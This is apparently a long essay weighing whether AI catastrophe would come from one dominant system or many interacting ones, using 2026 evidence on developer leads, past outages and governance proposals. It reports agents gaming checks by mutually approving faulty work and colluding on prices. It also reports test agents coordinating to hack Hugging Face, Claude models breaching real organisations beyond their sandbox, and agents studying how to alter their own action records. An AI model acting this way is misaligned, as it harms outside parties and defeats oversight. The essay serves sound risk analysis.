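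In July 2026, Andon Labs ran an Arena round with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. TechFeed reports that the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were. Each paid $1.50 per bottle of drink, and Sol proposed that nobody sell one for less than $2.15. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch account, reports that when the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced Sol's margin on each bottle by less than 2% and made it the cheapest seller. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 also broke truces.

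These agents were not loyal to one another, even though they knew they were all AIs. They readily proposed deals and broke them, because nothing enforced the deals. Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligences would unite depends on their being able to verify each other's promises, whereas these agents could not tell which model they were dealing with. The episode is therefore evidence against a natural alliance among today's AIs, but it does not test his argument.

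The set-up probably encouraged ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report, describes an earlier round in which agents were told they would be shut down if they made too little money. Agents under that threat are more like Sotala's desperate AIs than ordinary shop assistants. The models may also have suspected that nothing was real. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then did it anyway and called it something else. Such a suspicion could make a model behave worse than it would with real customers, if it thinks it is playing a game, or better, if it thinks it is being tested.

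### When agents correct one another

In some experiments, groups of AIs caught their own mistakes. Meiklejohn reports that in the MAST study, teams with an agent assigned to check the work failed less often, and that adding a check against the overall goal improved results by 15.6%. Hammond and colleagues cite older research in which groups of learning agents developed shared conventions and switched between them when necessary, even when this meant giving up individual goals.

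A project called MAS-FIRE introduced faults into AI teams to see whether they would recover. Meiklejohn reports that teams which passed work down a line, each agent relying on the one before, were extremely vulnerable, while teams that went back over their work withstood 79% to 91% of the faults. When the researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions without question, teams using GPT-5 withstood only 6.3% of the resulting faults, while those using DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, withstood 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes this difference to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones.

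Obedience, usually a good quality in an AI, removed a safeguard in this experiment. If the AI at the banks accepts whatever the AI at the grid tells it, one faulty agent can mislead both. An AI that questions other AIs would be safer, as long as it still followed legitimate human orders. The experiment tested faulty instructions in office-style tasks, so it does not show how either model would respond to a rival trying to recruit it.

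*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AIs stay loyal to each other. In 1,325 runs with three current models, including GPT-6-Luna, pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy. The reward favoured approving the work anyway, and the pairs made a habit of it. After being told that the reward had ended, one model kept approving the work in more than half of the later rounds, and the other two did so in nearly all of them. An operator therefore cannot assume that a bad habit will end when its original cause does.

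Replacing one member of the pair had mixed results. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule, and with two of the three models it led its partner to partly return to following it. While collusion still rewarded both members, bringing in a newcomer from a different developer was not enough to prevent it, and most of these pairs soon returned to approving each other's work.

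But once Cahyono changed the set-up so that the agents could follow the rule, they did. Agents that had been approving everything immediately began to reject faulty work, letting through only 2 of 135 pieces. This suggests that they had been adapting to a badly designed task rather than acting out of loyalty to their partners. Designers of AI institutions could therefore prevent some collusion by giving agents only rules they can follow. Agents that colluded to gain power would still have a reason to collude after such a repair, but this experiment did not include agents of that kind.

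## Observations of AI developers and of failures in deployed systems

Evidence from outside the laboratory bears on both routes. Observers can estimate how far ahead the leading developer is, since a long lead makes a single dominant AI more likely. They can also trace how past failures spread and ended among many interdependent systems.

### How fast one developer is moving

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

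According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding progress up to about 1.7 times what it would be without AI (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.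 Researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it might soon do so.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and find better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they may have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling it with the same computers takes four or nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

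Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and she calls her estimate very uncertain. Much of the uncertainty comes from Anthropic's redactions, which cover most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. This is weak evidence of a lead, since it implies that Anthropic knows useful things its rivals do not.

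### Whether a faster leader pulls away

When one company speeds up, its lead lengthens only if its rivals fail to match it. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and A then doubles its pace while B does not. After a year, A will have added twelve months to its lead, so B will need fifteen months to reach the level A has already reached. If B also doubles its pace, the difference in ability between them stays the same, and B can cover it in six weeks. The same technical breakthrough can therefore produce a dominant developer or bring the competitors closer together in time.

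Outsiders know much less about the other developers than about Anthropic. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, AI probably speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. If that is right, the gaps between the three may be growing. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. But METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

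Leads can also change suddenly. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's index in April 2026 than Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so a rival that kept to the old pace would have fallen about four months further behind. This is at least one real example to support Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument that unpredictable jumps lengthen the lag. Such jumps also make trends hard to estimate. If analysts assume that the trend changed with the earlier model Opus 4.5, Anthropic's rate of progress rises 1.9-fold. If they assume it changed with Opus 4.6, the rate rises more than fourfold, but that figure depends heavily on a single jump.

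### Models that outsiders cannot see

Most comparisons between developers use models that the public can buy, but a dominant AI would probably appear inside a company first. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump with an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. The acceleration is visible only when the graph includes Anthropic's internal models. Companies can also give those models far more computing power than an ordinary customer would buy.

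The gap between a developer's public and internal AI abilities depends partly on its release policy. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release but would at first restrict the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. If one developer releases new abilities immediately and another waits six months, their public models may look equal even though the second developer is six months ahead.

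Outsiders may also learn about an important advance long after it happens. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR published the review sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. If developers trail one another by only a few months, a delay that long could hide much of the period in which one of them might pull ahead.

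### Chinese models and Chinese computers

The gap between American and Chinese developers looks very different depending on whether one compares their models or their computers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that when China's DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, the company estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones. By late November, Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) put the American lead at nine months.

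The gap in computing power is many times larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is a study of one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with sales figures for Huawei's chips. The site's working chips are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about fourteen times as much computing power.

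That difference is unlikely to disappear soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker.

A comparison of two sites leaves out the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about twelve sites the size of Horinger. It could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh adds that Chinese developers have also used smuggled Nvidia chips and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. All three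 practices help explain how Chinese models stayed within months of the frontier. According to Parekh, the US government and American developers moved to stop all three in November 2026. If they succeed, the lag could grow.

Even when two developers' models are equally capable, the developer with more chips can run more copies. Carlsmith hoped that many somewhat weaker AIs could restrain one superintelligence. A developer six months behind the leader would be much less able to provide that restraint with one twenty-fifth as many chips as the leader than with the same number.

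All these estimates put the lags in months. No current AI is known to be able to permanently disable every competitor, so today's lags are useful mainly for estimating how large the gap might be when one can.

### Discoveries that arrive together

If two developers achieve the same difficult thing at about the same time, neither is likely to be far ahead. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The problem, which concerns the limits of calculation, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that as a table of numbers grows, computing its permanent takes far more additions and multiplications than computing a closely related quantity, its determinant. Both developers supplied versions that a computer can check.

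On 5 December, the two companies issued a "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography". While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This bears more directly on dominance than a theorem does, because an AI that alone could defeat such protections would have a real advantage over its rivals.

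Both episodes suggest a short lag, but publication dates are poor evidence of when discoveries were made. A company may hold a result for weeks and release it only when it hears that a competitor is about to publish. The companies chose to make a joint statement, so its date does not show whether they made their discoveries days or months apart.

The developers may have shared ideas even though they worked separately. Their models learn from much of the same scientific literature, and researchers talk to each other and change employers. Even the news that something is possible can save a rival much effort. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had announced improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the announcement showed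 other developers that AI could do original work in cryptography, which may have prompted them to look for similar attacks. A leak could have a similar effect and would be much harder for outsiders to detect.

Some coincidences would also happen by chance. Suppose that once a developer's AI is capable of solving a problem, it does so at a random time in the next 26 weeks, and the developer publishes immediately. If two developers reach that level together, the chance that they publish within a week of each other is about 7.5%. If one trails by 13 weeks, the chance is still 3.8%. In this example, a 13-week lag only halves the chance of a coincidence, and if both developers worked on 26 problems, they could still expect about one.

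The two episodes are therefore better evidence against a lead of several years than against one of several months. They also concern only Anthropic and OpenAI, not Google or the Chinese developers. A short lag between these two would do little to reduce concern about the many-AI route, because it means that two companies now have AIs that can find flaws in protections everybody relies on.

### The flash crash

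Shared reliance caused problems long before language models existed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The two federal agencies that regulate securities and futures markets published a joint account of the events later that year, "Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010".

At 2:32 in the afternoon, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company set its program to sell at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. The extra trading looked like demand. If such trades double the volume from 100,000 contracts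 a minute to 200,000, a program with that rule raises its sales from 9,000 to 18,000, even though no new buyer has appeared.

In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the futures lost more than 5% of their value. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to rise, even though the program kept selling for several more minutes.

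Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause when prices moved strangely, and when all those systems paused, hardly any buyers or sellers were left. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those of a few minutes earlier. By three o'clock most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

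US prosecutors in 2015 also blamed a trader in London who had placed orders he did not intend to carry out, so the cause remains in dispute. But the sequence supports the argument that systems can do harm together when each follows reasonable instructions. It also shows that a safeguard may help or hurt depending on who uses it. The exchange's pause applied to everyone at once and gave buyers time to return, while each firm that paused separately protected itself but left fewer traders in the market for the rest. If five AIs in charge of a country's networks each disconnected at the first sign of trouble, they might similarly cause the blackout each was trying to avoid.

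The recovery was easy partly because the companies behind the shares were unharmed and exchanges can cancel trades. There is no similar way to undo the failure of a hospital's power supply or the release of a pathogen.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage had a much simpler common cause, a faulty software update. CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 Coordinated Universal Time on 19 July 2024, it sent the update to customers' Windows computers. In its root-cause analysis that August, the company explained that the software was built to receive 20 pieces of information and the update made it try to read a twenty-first. Because the software ran deep inside the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

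CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had reached about 8.5 million devices by then. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but large organisations bought the software to protect their most important systems, so the outage hit airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters in many countries on the same day. Mac and Linux computers did not crash, nor did Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software.

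Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes but did not repair machines that could no longer start properly. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. About 99% of installations of the affected software were running again by 29 July, ten days after the error. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its operations took longer to recover than its computers because the system that matched crews to aircraft could not keep up with the backlog.

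In the β-factor model from engineering, this failure was almost entirely a shared fault. A bank with 10,000 protected computers was no safer than one with ten, because every machine could fail for the same reason. Using different operating systems did give protection, which fits the argument for variety. But an airline that kept some Mac computers still could not fly if the computers it used to assign crews all ran Windows.

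The outage also resembles Carlsmith's example in which a company lets Agent B rewrite the software on every machine to keep Agent A out. CrowdStrike's customers had given its security software broad access because it would have protected them less well with weaker access. The software then accidentally did damage that few attackers have matched. If it had been an AI trying to misuse its access, CrowdStrike's engineers might not have been able to withdraw the update after 78 minutes, as they did.

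### Agents that entered other systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' systems on their own initiative. On 8 July, OpenAI began a series of hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models, including the public GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. They were supposed to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent set up a message board that evening and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

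Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together to find a way to cheat. On 11 July this led about 700 agents to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and activity on the message board fell sharply late on 13 July. The investigators did not know why so many runs stopped when they did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

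OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and they mistook the outside systems for part of the test. Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that in one incident, malware ran on 15 systems before its removal.

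Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen information. But State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* notes that the earliest intrusions happened in April, so they went undiscovered for about three months. Two of the three organisations learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic contacted them. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but calculating how often such models break into real systems when they can would require knowing how many of the runs had a connection to the outside world.

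The OpenAI episode is the strongest evidence so far that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale against people's wishes. Agents in the vending-machine simulations proposed deals and broke them for a few cents, but some agents in the OpenAI episode risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the group. One organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents that investigators sampled at random had received work from it, directly or through others. This division of labour let the agents do things none could have done alone.

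The episode is limited evidence about a conspiracy of rival AIs, because all the agents came from one developer, many were copies of the same model, and a general way to cheat would help each of them without harming the others. Under the older of Carlsmith's two rules for counting AIs, some of them might even have been a single agent. AIs from five rival developers would find it much harder to reach a deal.

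Coordination also spread through imitation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its assignment but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This resembles Nagaraj and Lee's model, in which agents that copy one another multiply the average harm. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

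The agents' silence weakens the hope that AIs will inform on each other, but they had no reward for reporting and no rival to harm. An AI from a competing developer might have reported the scheme if it had been rewarded for doing so.

Breaking into another company counts as power-seeking on a small scale, since the agents gained access that nobody had intended them to have. But they wanted it for a test that would soon end. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and Anthropic's models were carrying out what they took to be an exercise. This shows that an agent with a narrow, temporary goal may still seize something useful along the way, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, though none of it resembles an attempt to govern.

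The two companies' incidents also happened close together in time, and so did their later discovery. Similar training may have given the models similar habits. But both companies were also running the same kind of test, in which a model succeeds by hacking, so the common cause may lie partly in how developers test their models.

Less than three days passed between the first message on the main board and the attack on Hugging Face, which gives a rough indication of how fast AIs can organise. Current lags between developers are much longer. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, attacks that take days and lags that last months would favour the leader. But defeating every rival developer would be a far larger job than attacking Hugging Face, a single company that the agents did not permanently disable.

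### What recovery depended on

Each of these failures ended because something outside the failing system still worked. The exchange could stop trading, technicians could reach the crashed computers, and OpenAI's agents ran on machines they did not control. The failing systems also did nothing to prevent repair. CrowdStrike's update did not hide from the technicians or restore itself after they deleted it.

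These recoveries offer little reassurance about the single-AI route, because they were recoveries from accidents, and a dominant AI would resist repair. The agent incidents are more relevant, because some of OpenAI's agents studied how to alter records of their own actions. If weaker AIs already try to do this, people should not expect a stronger one to leave reliable records of what it did.

The record contains more evidence about the many-AI route, where failures can occur without any AI resisting repair. It shows that shared dependence is already common, so people have not avoided the conditions in which one fault can harm thousands of organisations at once, but these conditions do not usually lead to collapse. In the terms used earlier, *v* may be high for some local form of vulnerability while *c*, the chance of catastrophe once vulnerable, is still low.

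It is hard to say from so few cases how low the chance of an irrecoverable failure is. If the crash, the outage and the incidents at the two developers were four independent trials, each with a 53% chance of proving irrecoverable, all four would still end in recovery about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). With a hundred recoveries in a row, the corresponding chance of irrecoverable failure would be 3%. Even then, the estimate would apply only to similar failures in similar societies.

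Kasirzadeh's story of a blackout in 2040 requires earlier damage to make each new shock harder to absorb. The flash crash and the CrowdStrike outage do not fit that pattern, because markets and computers soon worked much as before. They do support her claim about how far and fast a disturbance can travel. A better way to test her hypothesis would be to compare similar outages several years apart and see whether recovery was taking longer. The CrowdStrike repairs, which took about ten days even with skilled technicians available, could be a starting point.

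Early failures could also make later ones less likely. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the attack's investigators, calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get. The warning was unusually easy to understand because the agents had left tens of thousands of messages and much of their reasoning in plain language. Anthropic then searched for incidents of its own and found them. If OpenAI had kept quiet, two of the three organisations might still not know that an AI had been inside their systems.

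## Remedies attempted so far and the judgement of experts

Warnings help only if someone has the authority and means to act on them. Kasirzadeh argues that sudden and gradual catastrophes call for different authorities. To stop a superintelligence from seizing control, she proposes central oversight modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. To stop damage from accumulating, she would divide monitoring among many bodies, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds. She would combine the two in a tiered framework.

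Preventing the many-AI route would also require someone to watch how AIs from different developers behave towards one another, which neither tier clearly provides for. Central oversight would help against a training flaw that affects every developer's AI, and sector monitoring would help against erosion. But the AI at the banks and the AI in the government's systems might begin to approve each other's changes. The central body could have tested each model separately and found nothing wrong, and the banking regulator would see only half of the arrangement.

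### Rules for the most advanced models

The leading developers have safety frameworks, which are company policies that set out the precautions a model's dangerous abilities should trigger. Kasirzadeh classes these as enterprise risk management, meaning a company's efforts to limit its own risks. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is met if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. On 5 November 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic might already have crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

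The framework did produce a public warning, but a company that sets its own threshold also decides when it has crossed it. Holding back a dangerous model is only a partial remedy, because it keeps the model out of criminals' reach but the model could still escape. According to Axios' "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026), Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

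The European Union can legally constrain AI companies without relying on their goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026). For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. A company that expected to earn ten times that amount by launching early might risk the fine, but the prospect of losing the European market might still deter it.

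Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, possibly that same month, over the agents that had hacked other organisations during tests. The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law is weakest inside the developers' own laboratories, where a dominant AI would probably first appear.

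The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but its government has intervened forcefully. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

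That episode shows that a government can quickly take a model away from its customers, though the model still exists on its developer's computers. It did not test whether officials could recognise a dangerous model from 30 days of testing. No government has yet had to use these powers against an AI that was trying to take over. The international oversight in Kasirzadeh's plan is still a proposal.

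### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI capable of dominating the world, because the rival would either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain power over every other state. They therefore expect states to sabotage any such project, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

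The sabotage might begin with spying and secret tampering, such as hackers spoiling a model during training or blackmailed employees altering its data. If that failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defending against such attacks is impractical. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and spies and hackers could still get in.

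"Superintelligence Strategy" describes AI powers as already deterred from seeking dominance, without any treaty, because rivals could sabotage their projects. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper suggests that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from reckless regimes. The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections, so that rivals didn't attack a site that served only ordinary customers.

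The threat of sabotage has not visibly slowed development so far, since METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that no state yet believes a rival is close to a monopoly. But deterrence works only if a rival notices the danger in time, and a three-day takeoff would leave little time for sabotage. They also warn that an escaped AI might copy itself to scattered data centres, and it would then be too late to attack the original site.

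More rivals make both successful sabotage and false alarms more likely. In an invented example, three states each have a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous project in time to stop it, and a 5% chance of attacking a harmless one by mistake. If their decisions are independent, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of them stops the dangerous project, but also about a 14% chance that at least one attacks a harmless project.

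In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that fear of a rival's superintelligence could start a war between great powers. They respond to the argument that the United States should build superintelligence before China does because whoever has it first will gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they reply, China and Russia have a strong reason to stop the American project, especially if its AI might disable their nuclear weapons. Either country might consider a limited strike on data centres and chip factories less dangerous than letting the project succeed.

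Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realise what was at stake, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. The project might stay secret, but that is probably impossible at the scale required. Or rivals might believe they could win the race, but then the United States could not be confident of winning.

A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI, and then stop the few people in charge of the AI from seizing power at home. If a state had an independent 70% chance of avoiding each of these three dangers, it would avoid all of them about 34% of the time (0.7³).

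Both papers reject a race for monopoly, but they differ on limited attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks so that nobody has to use missiles. Katzke and Futerman warn that the option of a non-nuclear attack may make states more willing to strike, because they would expect milder retaliation. Both could be right, in which case better cyberattacks might make sabotage more frequent but less destructive.

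Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to verify it. They argue that each state would hold back if it trusted the others to do so, much as in RAND's model when racing would greatly harm all sides. They expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That may be difficult with today's developers, whose internal models are often closely related to the ones they sell. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any such treaty unless a threat of force backs it, so the two proposals might work better together.

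### One project or several

A government could also try to make AI safer by merging its country's developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several and finds that almost every advantage of merging could turn into a disadvantage.

A single Western project would have no Western competitor to race against. But competition also has benefits, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Combining all the West's computers might lengthen its lead over China, which would let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and the lead might not grow at all.

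Merging projects also has mixed effects on security. If each of three projects has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 27%. A single project with government protection might be much safer, but it would also be a far more attractive target, and could be less safe if spies tried hard enough. In the many-AI route, every stolen copy is another powerful AI that its developer no longer controls.

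The clearest drawback of having a single project is that power would become more concentrated. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had secretly made the project's AI loyal to a small group. A government could impose checks and balances on the project, but Forethought points out that it could also remove them later. The checks that companies place on one another by competing are harder to remove.

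Forethought's best guess is that merging AI projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it could allow a coup or a permanent dictatorship. It is very uncertain about this, and says that merging could make an AI takeover more or less likely. It therefore recommends measures that would help however many projects there are, rather than campaigning for or against a merger.

### Resilience and safety among agents

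Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on aligning every model or keeping models from people who would misuse them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already observed that many approaches to these risks focus on how developers build and release dangerous abilities, and argued that society becomes more resilient by getting better at adapting to those abilities.

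*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announces a new research organisation, so it offers an agenda, not yet a tested programme. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), gives more detail about what a programme might contain. It builds on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly connected. For example, one fault starts a fire while another happens to silence the alarm, and the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common.

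Some of Jackson's measures are cheap. A company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces dozens of unwanted deliveries instead of thousands. It can record which agent did what, and install a switch that stops one agent without stopping the rest. Power grid operators can keep a way to run the grid without AI. Local officials can find out before an emergency whether they have the legal power to disconnect a data centre, and whether anyone there could tell which customer's AI was causing the trouble.

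Measures like these are also among the most practical ways to make interacting agents safer. Jackson suggests that infrastructure operators monitor agents' combined behaviour as well as each agent's own. In OpenAI's July tests, an alarm that counted messages between agents meant to work alone might have sounded on the first evening. Giving agents only rules they can follow, as Cahyono's experiment suggested, would be another simple precaution. But nobody has shown that either method would work against capable agents trying to hide their cooperation.

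Most of this programme remains a proposal. According to Jackson, China's plan for spreading AI through its economy calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the American and European strategies also include work on risk. But in a 2026 survey of companies that already use AI, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The evidence that resilience works comes mainly from other fields, and some of it is discouraging. COVID-19 showed that countries need resilience when prevention fails, but also that it is difficult to build.

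One reason to expect progress is that resilience can pay for itself. Jackson compares a country that gets advanced AI first with a later one whose losses from accidents are 5% smaller. Suppose each gains 100 a year from AI and accidents cost the first country 98. The first country keeps 2, while the second loses about 93 and keeps almost 7, so the second eventually overtakes the first. If accidents cost the first country 102, it loses 2 a year while the second still gains about 3.

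This gives a selfish government a reason to invest, which most measures against a shared catastrophe do not. But the argument assumes that the leader's AI does not gain a decisive strategic advantage in the meantime, and Jackson deliberately excludes such extreme cases. Companies may also hesitate to invest if they expect to suffer from a careless neighbour's accidents even if they do.

### When one remedy weakens another

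Central oversight could make shared failures more likely if it led every developer to use the same safety method. In the earlier example, five AIs each had a 10% chance of going wrong, and a fifth of that risk was shared, so all five failed together about 2% of the time. Suppose a regulator requires a better method that halves each AI's chance of going wrong to 5%, but three-fifths of the remaining risk comes from flaws in that method. A single dominant AI would be half as likely to go wrong, but the chance of all five going wrong together would rise to 3% (0.6 × 5%). A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a safety standard and letting developers meet it in different ways.

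Sabotage could make society more fragile. A data centre that is training a dangerous model may also run AIs for hospitals and banks, so attacking it could cause the failures that resilience programmes try to prevent. Building data centres in remote places would keep residents away from missile strikes, but patients would still be at risk if their hospital relied on those computers. States would probably also use AI to carry out the cyberattacks, which would increase the number of powerful agents with the means to do damage.

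Sector monitoring carries a smaller risk of its own, because a shared record of which systems are close to failure would be very useful to an AI or hostile state that wanted to make them fail. The monitoring bodies would have to share enough information to see how problems combine, but not so much that anyone who stole it could identify every vulnerable system.

Other measures help against both routes. Better computer security makes it harder for one AI to escape and for a fault to spread between companies. Engineers who can run a grid by hand protect a country against a flood, and they also give an AI less leverage if it threatens to switch the grid off. These measures would not stop a superintelligence with many other ways to take over, but people can adopt them without first deciding which route is more likely.

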